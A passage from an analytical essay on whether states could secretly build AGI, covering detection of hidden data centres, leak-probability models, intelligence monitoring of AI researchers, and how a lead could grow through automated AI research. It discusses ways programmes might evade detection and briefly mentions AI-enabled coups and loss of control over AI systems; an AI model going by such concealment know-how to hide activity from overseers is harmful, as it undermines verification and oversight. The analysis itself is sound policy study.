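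A site of that size would stand out among ordinary data centres, since estimates of how many worldwide exceed even 10 MW range from 335 to 1,325. It would be modest among AI data centres, as the plans for Abilene in Texas alone total about 3,400 MW. The NSA's data centre at Bluffdale, perhaps the best-known classified one, reportedly has a power supply of about 65 MW, so a government could not simply install the new chips in a building like that.

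Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 that the largest known training run had used about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. A site with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take about four months to do as much. But if the largest runs have since kept growing about fourfold a year, the same site would now need more than two years to match one. Newer chips would shorten that, and better algorithms would let the programme get more from each operation, but a secret site that stayed the same size would still fall behind.

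Epoch's estimate of a US "AI Manhattan Project", by Arden Berg and Anson Ho, shows what a government could do if it did not try to hide the site. They assumed that the government would start the project, combine the private sector's computing power and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They put Apollo's share at 0.8%, which is twice the share that Levin and Maas used and would be $244 billion a year today.

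With that much money each year for three years, the project could carry out a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. As a check, Berg and Ho projected that Nvidia's sales to American customers would supply the computing power of about 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. They settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, around 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training needed.

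The chips would draw 7.4 GW, assuming that new hardware became 40% more energy-efficient each year. This is more than New York City uses on average (5.7 GW), but less than the 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity that power companies already planned to add in 2027.

They assumed that money and political support would be plentiful, and did not predict that the project would happen. They warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that developers need time for smaller test runs before a very large one. No such project had begun in public by December 2026, so the date now looks too early, but the estimate is still a useful guide to the project's scale. The project would need 27 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch had counted only 20.2 million frontier chips in the world, so it could not hide its purchases from anyone in the industry.

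### How well researchers can find hidden sites

Most published research on detection is about how countries could enforce a treaty limiting AI development. The clearest error rates come from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten, who report these results, acknowledge that the 10 MW limit is based on this one study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

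Larger data centres are easier to spot partly because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre, enough for about 10,000 H100s by Koopmanschap and Barten's rounded figures, needs cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1 MW one fits inside a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside.

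Rahman says that frontier-scale data centres cannot be hidden because they use too much power and space. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find a hidden data centre whose operators were careful about security, though suppliers of specialised equipment might reveal it. A government could spread the work over many small sites, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and that some of those technicians would probably report the operation.

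*An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, a 2026 article, is more confident that chip sales, satellite images and electricity data would expose large projects. A commenter objected that governments would not let inspectors into classified sites. Another replied that a refusal would be grounds for suspicion, as it is at nuclear enrichment plants. But a refusal is suspicious only if refusals are rare. The United States and China have many classified buildings unrelated to AGI, and without a treaty, neither has to admit the other's inspectors to any of them.

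### How many people can keep a secret

The physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a way to estimate how long a secret can last. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of revealing it in any year, whether deliberately or by accident. If N people know, the chance that at least one of them reveals it within a year is

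φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance that the secret has come out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ).

Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one person exposes a secret in a given year, from a few secrets that came out, including the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme and the Tuskegee experiment, in which American officials left men with syphilis untreated. His lowest estimate was about four in a million. Schneier's *The Mathematics of Conspiracy* reports that, by this method, a faked Moon landing would have come to light within 3.7 years.

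With the same value of p, an AGI programme known to 1,000 people would have a 2% chance of exposure over five years, rising to 81% if 100,000 people knew. Grimes concluded that secrets shared by 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable, but this conclusion is too strong for a project that needs only a few years of secrecy.

Critics found mistakes in the mathematics. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* says that a basic error undermines the whole model. The formula is most obviously wrong when the number of people who know falls over time, for instance because some die. The calculated chance that the secret has already come out can then fall too, which is impossible. When the number stays the same, a correct formula is L = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt), which changes the results only a little.

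The value of p is a bigger problem. One reader in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called Grimes's values "completely unsupportable". Grimes drew them from secrets that came out, and nobody can count the secrets that were kept. A commenter in *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a forum discussion about leaks from dangerous AI projects, offered a very different rate. About 5 million Americans held security clearances, yet the commenter could think of only 10 or 20 leaks made for ethical reasons in two decades. That works out at 0.1 to 0.2 leaks per million people per year.

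| People who know | Grimes's formula | Correct formula, same p | Correct formula, commenter's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 2% | 0.05–0.1% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 87% | 5–10% |

The commenter's rate is probably too low for an AGI programme, because most people with clearances never learn anything that shocks them, whereas many AI researchers believe a careless project could kill everyone. Governments can also encourage leaks. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewarding people who report secret projects and granting them and their families asylum. At either rate, a small programme would probably go five years without a leak, but the same can't be said of a very large one.

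The Manhattan Project shows why counting employees can mislead. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). With Grimes's p, the correct formula gives a project of that size about an 80% chance of exposure within three years. Yet most of the public and most of the workers did not learn its purpose until the bombing of Hiroshima, and Harry Truman learned the full story only after he became president. Secrecy therefore depended on the far smaller number of people who knew enough to reveal the purpose. Soviet intelligence needed only a few of them as sources, and Stalin knew about the bomb before the American public did.

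An AGI programme could divide its work in the same way. Electricians and guards would not need to know what a data centre was training. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing model weights, told AI Frontiers that even the strictest protection would require only small groups to work in sealed rooms, because most laboratory staff don't need direct access to the weights. But the people who designed the training run would know roughly what they were making, and they are the people rivals most want to recruit.

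### The researchers who have not disappeared

People who doubt that the United States has a secret AGI programme often point out that the best-known AI researchers still work in public view. During the Second World War, famous physicists moved to places such as Los Alamos, which did not appear on maps. If the government had done the same with AI researchers, their colleagues would know. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of people with relevant skills, and far fewer lead the work at the frontier.

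This is good evidence against a large, separate American programme that recruited from the leading companies. Besides the problem of pay, such a programme would struggle to vet many of the top AI researchers who come from China, by some counts nearly half of the total, and others would refuse to live in isolation. The argument is weaker for China, where many capable researchers are little known abroad and could change jobs without attracting foreign attention.

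One reply is that a government does not need famous researchers if it starts with a company's model. A small team could adapt the model on classified machines, and the US military already runs commercial models on its classified networks. The team might also make discoveries with very little equipment. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that needed less computing power than eight H100 chips. Nobody has a reliable way to find a cluster that small.

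Such a team could make a strong model better at hacking or analysing intelligence, but it would still be far from AGI. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so the team would eventually need a big cluster to test them. If the company's model were already close to AGI, the team might need to do much less, but then the company would have done most of the work.

A government could also hide the programme inside a company. The researchers would keep their jobs, and the chips, electricity and buildings would have an obvious commercial purpose. It would be a state AGI programme because officials would secretly choose the training runs and decide who used the results. Research on finding undeclared data centres would not help expose it, because the data centre's location would already be public.

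The missing-researchers argument does not apply to this case, but the company's other employees might reveal the government's role. They move between rival companies and talk to former colleagues, and in July 2026 more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies publicly called for an international effort to slow automated AI development. A signatory who discovered that officials were secretly directing training runs would have a strong reason to speak out. The government could limit the risk by telling only a few executives, who would present its decisions as their own. This would be easier for a single training run than for a whole programme, because over time staff would start to ask why the company kept making choices that did not suit its customers.

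### What a government could hide, and for how long

A small team that adapted existing models could probably stay hidden for years. The 2% figure from Grimes's model was for 1,000 people, and such a team might have only 100. Secrecy could last even longer if AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people would need to know.

A separate site with about 100,000 chips is harder to hide. Engineers built Colossus in just over four months, though Epoch notes that people in the industry usually consider 16 months impressive for a similar project. A training run as large as any known in mid-2025 would add four months, so the government would need to keep the secret for 8 to 20 months. A foreign intelligence service would probably notice the site during construction, but might take it for a commercial data centre until the run was over. To match the companies' newest models, the programme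 would have to run for much longer or keep adding chips, and either would make discovery more likely.

A programme inside a company could hide its physical traces indefinitely, so it would stay secret only as long as the people who knew about it kept quiet. In the United States, the secret might last a year or two if officials directed more than an occasional training run. It could last longer in China, where employees who wanted to expose such a programme would have more to fear from their government and could turn to fewer newspapers. But if Harris and Harris are right about Chinese spying on American laboratories, the Chinese government might learn of an American programme long before American voters did.

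## How intelligence agencies can monitor AI researchers

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be "looking very hard for promising AI projects". He attributed this to a widespread belief that superintelligence was far off. If respected scientists came to think it might be close, he expected the major agencies to start monitoring the people who worked on it. Governments could then promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress.

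Bostrom thought an agency that only wanted to track the leading project could watch the few best-funded projects. To stop all unauthorised work, it would have to watch far more people, because small groups and individuals could make some progress too. AI research needed only a personal computer, and some of the theory only pen and paper. He still thought an agency could identify most of the capable people with a long-standing interest in AGI.

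The sociologist Mark Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, finds the passage politically naive, especially for assuming that technology firms were not already tied to the national security system. He is right that these ties existed, since the NSA's PRISM programme was obtaining users' messages from Google, Microsoft and other companies years before the book appeared. But an agency can demand a company's data without asking how close the company is to AGI, so the ties don't show that agencies were looking for AGI projects in 2014.

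Intelligence agencies are paying more attention to AI now. The CIA set up a centre for technology and other transnational issues in 2021, and the NSA is helping to decide which models count as frontier models. This has not led to nationalisation. Bostrom described a researcher working on a personal computer, but companies at the frontier now need very large computing sites that satellites can see. This makes the leading projects easier to monitor than he expected. Being able to see these sites helps much less with stopping all AI work, because many new techniques still come from small experiments.

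### Collection on foreign projects

An agency collecting intelligence on a foreign AI project is mainly interested in the project's managers, the people who design its training runs, and the officials and suppliers who deal with them. It can read the researchers' papers, follow job advertisements and conference programmes, and note who has moved where and what the laboratory is buying. It may also intercept messages or recruit someone inside the project.

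Intelligence agencies can also learn something when researchers stop publishing. In 1940, American physicists began holding back papers on fission. Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, noticed the lack of fission papers while searching foreign journals for reactions to the discovery. He inferred that the Allies were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. He was right, but Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about the bomb in 1941, so it is unclear how much his letter added.

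The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had fled Germany for Britain, used a similar method. He studied a German journal's lists of the physics lectures at each university. He recalled in his memoirs that most of his former colleagues were in their usual posts and teaching their usual subjects, which suggested that Germany had no crash programme. He was broadly right, but Allied leaders could hardly rely on lecture lists when a mistake might have lost them the war.

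In late 1943 the US Army set up the Alsos mission to find out whether Germany was building an atomic bomb. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, knew German physics well but had not worked on the Manhattan Project, so he could have revealed little if the Germans had captured him. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission found papers showing that Germany had no bomb and had not got past early experiments. In April 1945 it found a small reactor in a cave at Haigerloch that had never sustained a chain reaction.

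Fear of a German bomb was a main reason for starting the Manhattan Project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in December 1944 after learning that Germany was not building one, but nearly all his colleagues stayed and the project continued. If an intelligence agency established today that a rival had no AGI programme, the agency's government might be just as reluctant to end its own.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) argues that American case officers, who recruit and run spies, might not recognise valuable information about AI if they heard it. The CIA's journal published the article as the personal view of Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer. He proposes giving every case officer basic training in AI and a regularly updated list of what to look for, including the performance and security of frontier models, ways around export controls, and incidents in which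 people lost control of an AI system.

He also thinks AI researchers may have unusual reasons to become spies. Some care little whether the United States or China wins, because they think AI may kill everyone. He suggests telling them that only the United States can ensure AI is developed carefully. Other governments can make the same claim about themselves, so the same fear could lead American researchers to help a foreign service.

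American agencies collect intelligence abroad mainly under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. It requires no court order for spying on a foreigner overseas. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008 and has renewed several times, lets agencies obtain foreigners' messages from American companies. In 2022 President Biden signed an order that forbade agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but allowed it for national security. Under that rule, the NSA could study a Chinese laboratory's unpublished methods to judge the threat, but could not give them to OpenAI to help it win customers. This distinction would be hard to maintain if officials came to see OpenAI's lead as a matter of national security.

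In Britain, the Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets MI6, which runs spies abroad, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications, act for the country's economic well-being as well as its national security. To intercept messages, they normally need a warrant that a minister issues and a judicial commissioner approves. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 authorises its intelligence agencies to work at home and abroad and obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to support them. Lawyers disagree about how much this compels researchers living abroad, but those with family in China may not feel free to refuse to help.

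Spies cannot reliably learn when a project will succeed, because its own researchers don't know. A source can report that a laboratory plans a larger training run and that its managers are excited, but this is true of most frontier laboratories most of the time. Sources can also lie. Mulligan warns that a foreigner with a plausible job title could use a language model to invent reports and sell them, and that such reports are becoming harder to detect. An agency that had never recruited a source in a Chinese laboratory would have little to check these reports against.

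### Counterintelligence at home

Counterintelligence officers watch people with access to secrets for large file transfers, undisclosed jobs, unexplained money, and hidden travel or contacts. Employers see much of this before any agency does, because they own the computers and issue the building passes.

The prosecution of Linwei Ding shows how much such monitoring can prove. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes them as over 2,000 pages about the chips, networks and software that let thousands of processors train a large model together. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. Mint's *500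 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's Google pass to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting his company.

The indictment says that Google first questioned Ding about uploads in December 2023, about 19 months after they began. By then he had told investors that he could copy and improve on Google's system. Google then searched his network activity and found the earlier transfers.

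In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts on 20 August. Unlike the theft counts, the espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The judge found too little evidence that he had such intent or knowledge during the months when he was copying the files. Prosecutors had stressed his application to a Shanghai government talent scheme, but he did not apply until late 2023.

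*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison. He is appealing. The State Department has meanwhile imposed sanctions on his business network, which did not require proving anything to a jury, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The court record supports the claim that someone stole valuable AI secrets and hoped to use them in China. It does not show that the Chinese state sent Ding, and it is weak support for Harris and Harris's claim that China has penetrated every leading American laboratory.

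The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created the federal charges of economic espionage and trade secret theft. To wiretap a suspected foreign agent inside the United States, the FBI normally has to show a special court probable cause that the person is one. The court cannot approve surveillance of an American solely because of constitutionally protected speech. In Britain, the National Security Act 2023 made obtaining trade secrets for a foreign power a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Many foreign researchers also need government clearance to work on sensitive subjects at British universities.

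China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers any documents or data related to national security and interests. It lets officers inspect electronic devices and lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they might harm national security abroad. In early 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. China has published no such rule for AI staff, though the law would allow one.

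Frontier developers have introduced controls of their own. Anthropic said in 2025 that it required two people to authorise certain access to model weights and limited how fast data could leave its systems. *The Financial Times* has reported that Google and OpenAI screen staff more strictly because of Chinese espionage. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these controls work.

In AI Frontiers, Anne Neuberger, who was the NSA's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets in 2013, describes a similar system at the agency. The NSA began to treat every employee as a possible threat, watched for unusual behaviour and required two people to approve the riskiest actions. A standard government background check can take months or even years, while an AI company may want to hire someone next week.

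File transfers and travel records can show what a person did, but often not why. An engineer who hides a second job may be a spy or may simply want a second salary. Monitoring also cannot record what researchers remember when they leave a job.

### Enforcing a ban on research

No country currently monitors AI researchers to enforce a ban, but some people think countries will have to. The reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe, whoever built it. Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), each country would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent any work that makes material progress towards it. That includes research as well as large training runs, since a better algorithm could let someone build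 a dangerous model with fewer chips.

An earlier version would have given much of the checking to a new international agency. *Article IX* suggests that the agency could monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who had worked on forbidden subjects, and interview both them and people now working on related subjects. The 2025 draft relies more on the existing intelligence services of the United States, China and other members. Governments would gather intelligence on people able to contribute to forbidden research, interview them and encourage whistleblowers, preferably using the least intrusive methods possible. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved techniques.

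Interviews work best when the person is free to talk. In November 2002, the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists in private and to take them abroad. Many scientists insisted on a witness or a tape recorder, presumably because they feared what their government would do if they spoke alone. The inspectors found no revived nuclear programme, a finding that later proved correct, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. A Chinese or American researcher who was secretly working for the state would have similar reasons to be careful in an interview.

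A treaty register of capable researchers would also help anyone who wanted to attack them. Israel killed more than ten Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, and Iran had earlier accused international inspectors of leaking scientists' names. Governments worried about sabotage might refuse to hand over the list, or leave their most important researchers off it.

The nearest American precedent for policing AI research is the NSA's dispute with academic cryptographers. In July 1977, an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineering society, warning that cryptographers might break arms export law by publishing or discussing their work. The NSA said he had acted on his own. At a conference that October, the Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented his students' papers himself, because a lawyer had advised that the university could defend him more easily than them. In 1978 the government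 imposed secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions, one by the computer scientist George Davida, and withdrew both orders after protests.

In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised that using the export rules to license cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with researchers. In 1981 a panel of university representatives and officials proposed that researchers voluntarily submit papers to the agency before publication, and some did. The NSA saw some papers early but gained little power to stop any, and public cryptography continued to flourish.

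A research ban in the United States would face the same constitutional objection, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. The Atomic Energy Act is a stronger model, since it treats nuclear weapon designs as secret even when a private citizen works them out. In 1979 the government obtained a temporary order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Congress would have to pass a comparable law for AI, and the courts might still strike it down.

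The British Parliament could pass a law restricting research, though judges could declare it incompatible with human rights. China already has the powers to keep researchers at home and inspect their devices. It could enforce a ban more easily than either democracy, but foreign governments would find it harder to tell whether it was doing so.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the proposal would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it now, but accept that the political will does not yet exist. They also warn that new methods of developing AI could weaken it. Governments would then have to rely more on monitoring people, which is poorly suited to the task. Following a physicist can lead an agency to a reactor, but a mathematician can work at home, where following her would reveal almost nothing. A ban is most likely to hold while turning a good idea into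 dangerous AI still requires a large computing site.

### Why a wide search produces false leads

Suppose 20,000 people have the skills to work on AGI, and 20 of them belong to a secret project. An agency screens all 20,000 using their publications, travel and contacts. The screening flags 90% of the project's members and 5% of everyone else, which would be unusually accurate for this kind of evidence.

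The agency would get 0.9 × 20 = 18 true leads and 0.05 × 19,980 = 999 false ones. The chance that any one suspect belongs to the project is therefore

18 ÷ (18 + 999) ≈ 1.8%.

Two members of the project would escape notice. Investigating each of the 1,017 suspects for two weeks would take about 39 years of work, nearly all of it spent on innocent people. This is because members of the project are so rare, and a more powerful computer would not change that.

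A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 16 true leads and 50 false ones, so roughly one suspect in four would be guilty. But the mistakes would often be related. A Chinese-born researcher might look suspicious on travel, contacts and phone calls because her parents live in Shanghai.

Starting with fewer people is usually better. If satellite pictures or purchase records led the agency to one suspicious site, and all 20 members were among 500 people linked to it, the original test would produce 18 true leads and 24 false ones. Mulligan makes the same point about spies who leave messages in discarded paper cups. A security service cannot investigate everyone who drops litter, but it can investigate every known or suspected intelligence officer who does.

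### Lost talent, chilled research and abuse

False suspicion does harm beyond wasting time. The Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, but many of its later cases were against academics accused of hiding links with China. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though others were abroad or awaiting trial.

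FBI agents followed Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his son for nearly two years. At Hu's trial, an agent admitted using false information to portray him as a Chinese spy. Prosecutors had charged Hu only with hiding a position at a Chinese university, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative, the programme behind the prosecution, in February 2022. It said it had found no racial bias, but acknowledged that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

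Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 American researchers of Chinese descent around the time the programme ended. In their 2023 paper, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61% had thought about leaving the United States, and 45% of those who had won federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and the pandemic had also increased hostility towards Asian Americans. Ruixue Jia and colleagues used publication records to study a related set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health. They found that scientists who had worked with Chinese partners became less productive than similar scientists who had worked with partners in other countries. This is better evidence that the investigations themselves did harm, but it concerns the life sciences rather than AI.

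Driving away a foreign researcher can harm a country for decades. In 1950 the United States accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of being a communist. After restricting his movements for years, it let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the development of Chinese missiles. A country that wants to stay ahead in AI needs foreign researchers, many of them Chinese, and those it drives away may take home the tacit skill that is hardest to steal through spying. China's travel limits carry a similar risk, because talented Chinese students abroad may hesitate to return if China might not let them leave again.

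Police in the United States also watch AI's critics, which is different from watching researchers. *WIRED* reported in May 2026 that local intelligence offices had been circulating warnings about "anti-tech extremism". The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) then described a December 2025 bulletin from a fusion centre in Philadelphia, where local, state and federal police share information. The centre's analysts had collected social media posts opposing data centres and listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" and calls for boycotts among the signs of a growing threat. They acknowledged that they had no specific information about plans to attack local data centres. Philadelphia's police replied that such assessments do not treat lawful speech as criminal.

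The analysts in Philadelphia wanted to protect buildings from the public and had no interest in how AI models were trained. But some of the people who develop AI also object to how it is being developed. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the July call to slow automated AI development. An agency that held files on them as possible targets of foreign spies could also search those files for people it considered troublemakers.

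American agencies have misused such powers before. Defending Rights & Dissent's *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026) recounts how the FBI spied on Martin Luther King Jr. and opponents of the Vietnam War in the name of domestic security, and how in the 1980s it investigated critics of military aid to El Salvador as international terrorists. It also argues that a presidential memorandum of September 2025 encourages the FBI to treat left-wing opinions as a step towards terrorism. The group campaigns against such surveillance, but Congress documented much of the earlier history in the 1970s.

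Monitoring the few people who can copy a frontier model's weights seems worth these risks. The employees know about it, the rules can apply regardless of nationality, and a single theft could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Closely monitoring the whole field would affect perhaps a thousand times as many people, and most of the people it flagged would be innocent. Someone who shares MIRI's view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone could reasonably accept even that. But for a government that mainly wants to stay ahead of its rivals, monitoring the whole field would probably do more harm than good, because the researchers most likely to leave are the ones it needs.

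## What a head start of a few years would change

In the 2011 discussion of Robin Hanson's views, Carl Shulman wrote that a four-year gap, like the one between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests, would be "a long, long time" for human-level AI to drive an intelligence explosion in one place. Hanson had called the Manhattan Project a wartime anomaly and pointed out that governments never managed to restrict encryption or supercomputers for long. Shulman replied that the benefits of secrecy, relative to its drawbacks, would be far greater for human-level AI than for either technology. He accepted that software is easier to steal than a bomb, but didn't think this changed the conclusion.

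The United States' nuclear head start changed less than one might expect. By the middle of 1948 the country had only about 50 bombs, and its monopoly did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin. Shulman expected a four-year head start in AI to matter much more, because AI might help its owner design better AI, whereas owning a bomb does not help anyone design a much better bomb.

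### The arithmetic of a lead

METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled about every seven months, and some newer estimates are closer to four months. If the leader and the follower move along the same curve, the leader's model can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the follower's can, where L is the lead and d is the doubling time, both in months.

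| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |
| 4 years | 4,096 times | 116 times |

If the follower's model can finish one day's work, then with a four-year lead at the faster rate, the leader's model could finish 4,096 working days' worth, or about 16 years' work for one person. At the slower rate, it could finish about half a year's work.

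These figures do not measure a country's power. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check, unlike most of the decisions a general or a minister makes. A country that is behind could also split a long job into shorter ones and have people combine the results, so its model would not be 4,096 times less useful. And even with a brilliant planner, a country would still need time to build more ships and factories.

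The trend may not hold for four years either. It has depended on developers using several times as much computing power each year, which they cannot keep doing indefinitely. But if AI takes over much of AI research, progress could be faster than in either column.

### How far apart the leading models are

Nobody can measure the gap between two state AGI programmes, because no such programme is publicly known to be at the frontier. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons of companies' models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Most of the leading open models are Chinese. Counting both open and closed models, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

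Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on a long simulated attack. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking.

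Estimates of the lag depend heavily on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's own results for its V4 Pro model suggested a lag of about two months, but the US government's testers at CAISI put it at about eight. CAISI's figure is more credible because it committed to its tests in advance and some of them were not public. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that is true of Epoch's index, the four-month lag it shows would also be closer to eight.

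In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 model had beaten the best American models at one kind of coding. A week later, the government testers' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that in a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, it never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts, whereas the leading models succeeded in about 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one attempt out of ten, so a model can be well behind the leaders and still be able to break into a small, badly defended network.

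All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that this differs from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. That could take longer if the follower runs short of chips. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) reported at the end of November that the lag could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

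The figures also leave out models that companies have not released. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, note that Anthropic had developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by March 2024 but did not release it until June. The leaders may therefore be a few months further ahead than public tests show, unless Chinese companies hold back their models for just as long.

### How months could become years

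To get years ahead of the rest of the world, a state would probably have to take over the companies' work and then widen their lead.

A merged American project could extend the country's lead partly by pooling chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China only three to six months behind, even though America has five times as much computing power. The gap is this small partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that America has roughly 16 times as much computing power and that China lags by six and a half months. If the computing power behind the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, a 16-fold advantage equals two years of growth. American companies seem to be turning only about a quarter of that into a lead, because they duplicate one another's work and because Chinese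 companies learn from them. A merged project could recover some of the difference, though China could merge its companies too.

A state could also slow its rivals down. Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies stopped Chinese companies from evading export controls and distilling American models, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would profit from weaker competition, and its figure is a hope rather than a measurement. Its plan would leave companies in charge of development. Davidson and colleagues think a centralised government project could gain "many years", and could extend its lead by buying more chips or sabotaging rivals, but they do not show how they arrived at that estimate.

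The main reason to expect a small lead to grow is that AI may come to do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better AI, and the better AI adds to the workforce again. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but people still did much of the work. AI could take over a growing share of it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that some people conclude that whoever automates AI research first, even by a small margin, will have a lead nobody can close.

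That depends on how long each round of the loop takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the generation time. Suppose each round doubles the ability of the AI. If every round takes 12 months, a rival that starts six months later never falls more than one round behind. But suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The total time for all the rounds is then

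12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months.

After 21 months, the leader has finished three rounds and the rival one. Just before 24 months, the leader has finished ten rounds, and its AI is about 1,000 times as able as at the start. The rival is still on its second round.

No real project could keep halving the time like this, because experiments need chips and a large model takes months to train. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that many of these rounds might take months or years. If they did, a six-month lead might be shorter than one round.

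Davidson has estimated a 40% chance that, once AI research is fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress in four months as in the previous three years. In that case, a four-month lead would be like having ChatGPT when everyone else had GPT-2, a model from 2019 that struggled to write a coherent page. The estimate is one researcher's judgement about something nobody has observed.

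### Why a lead might shrink

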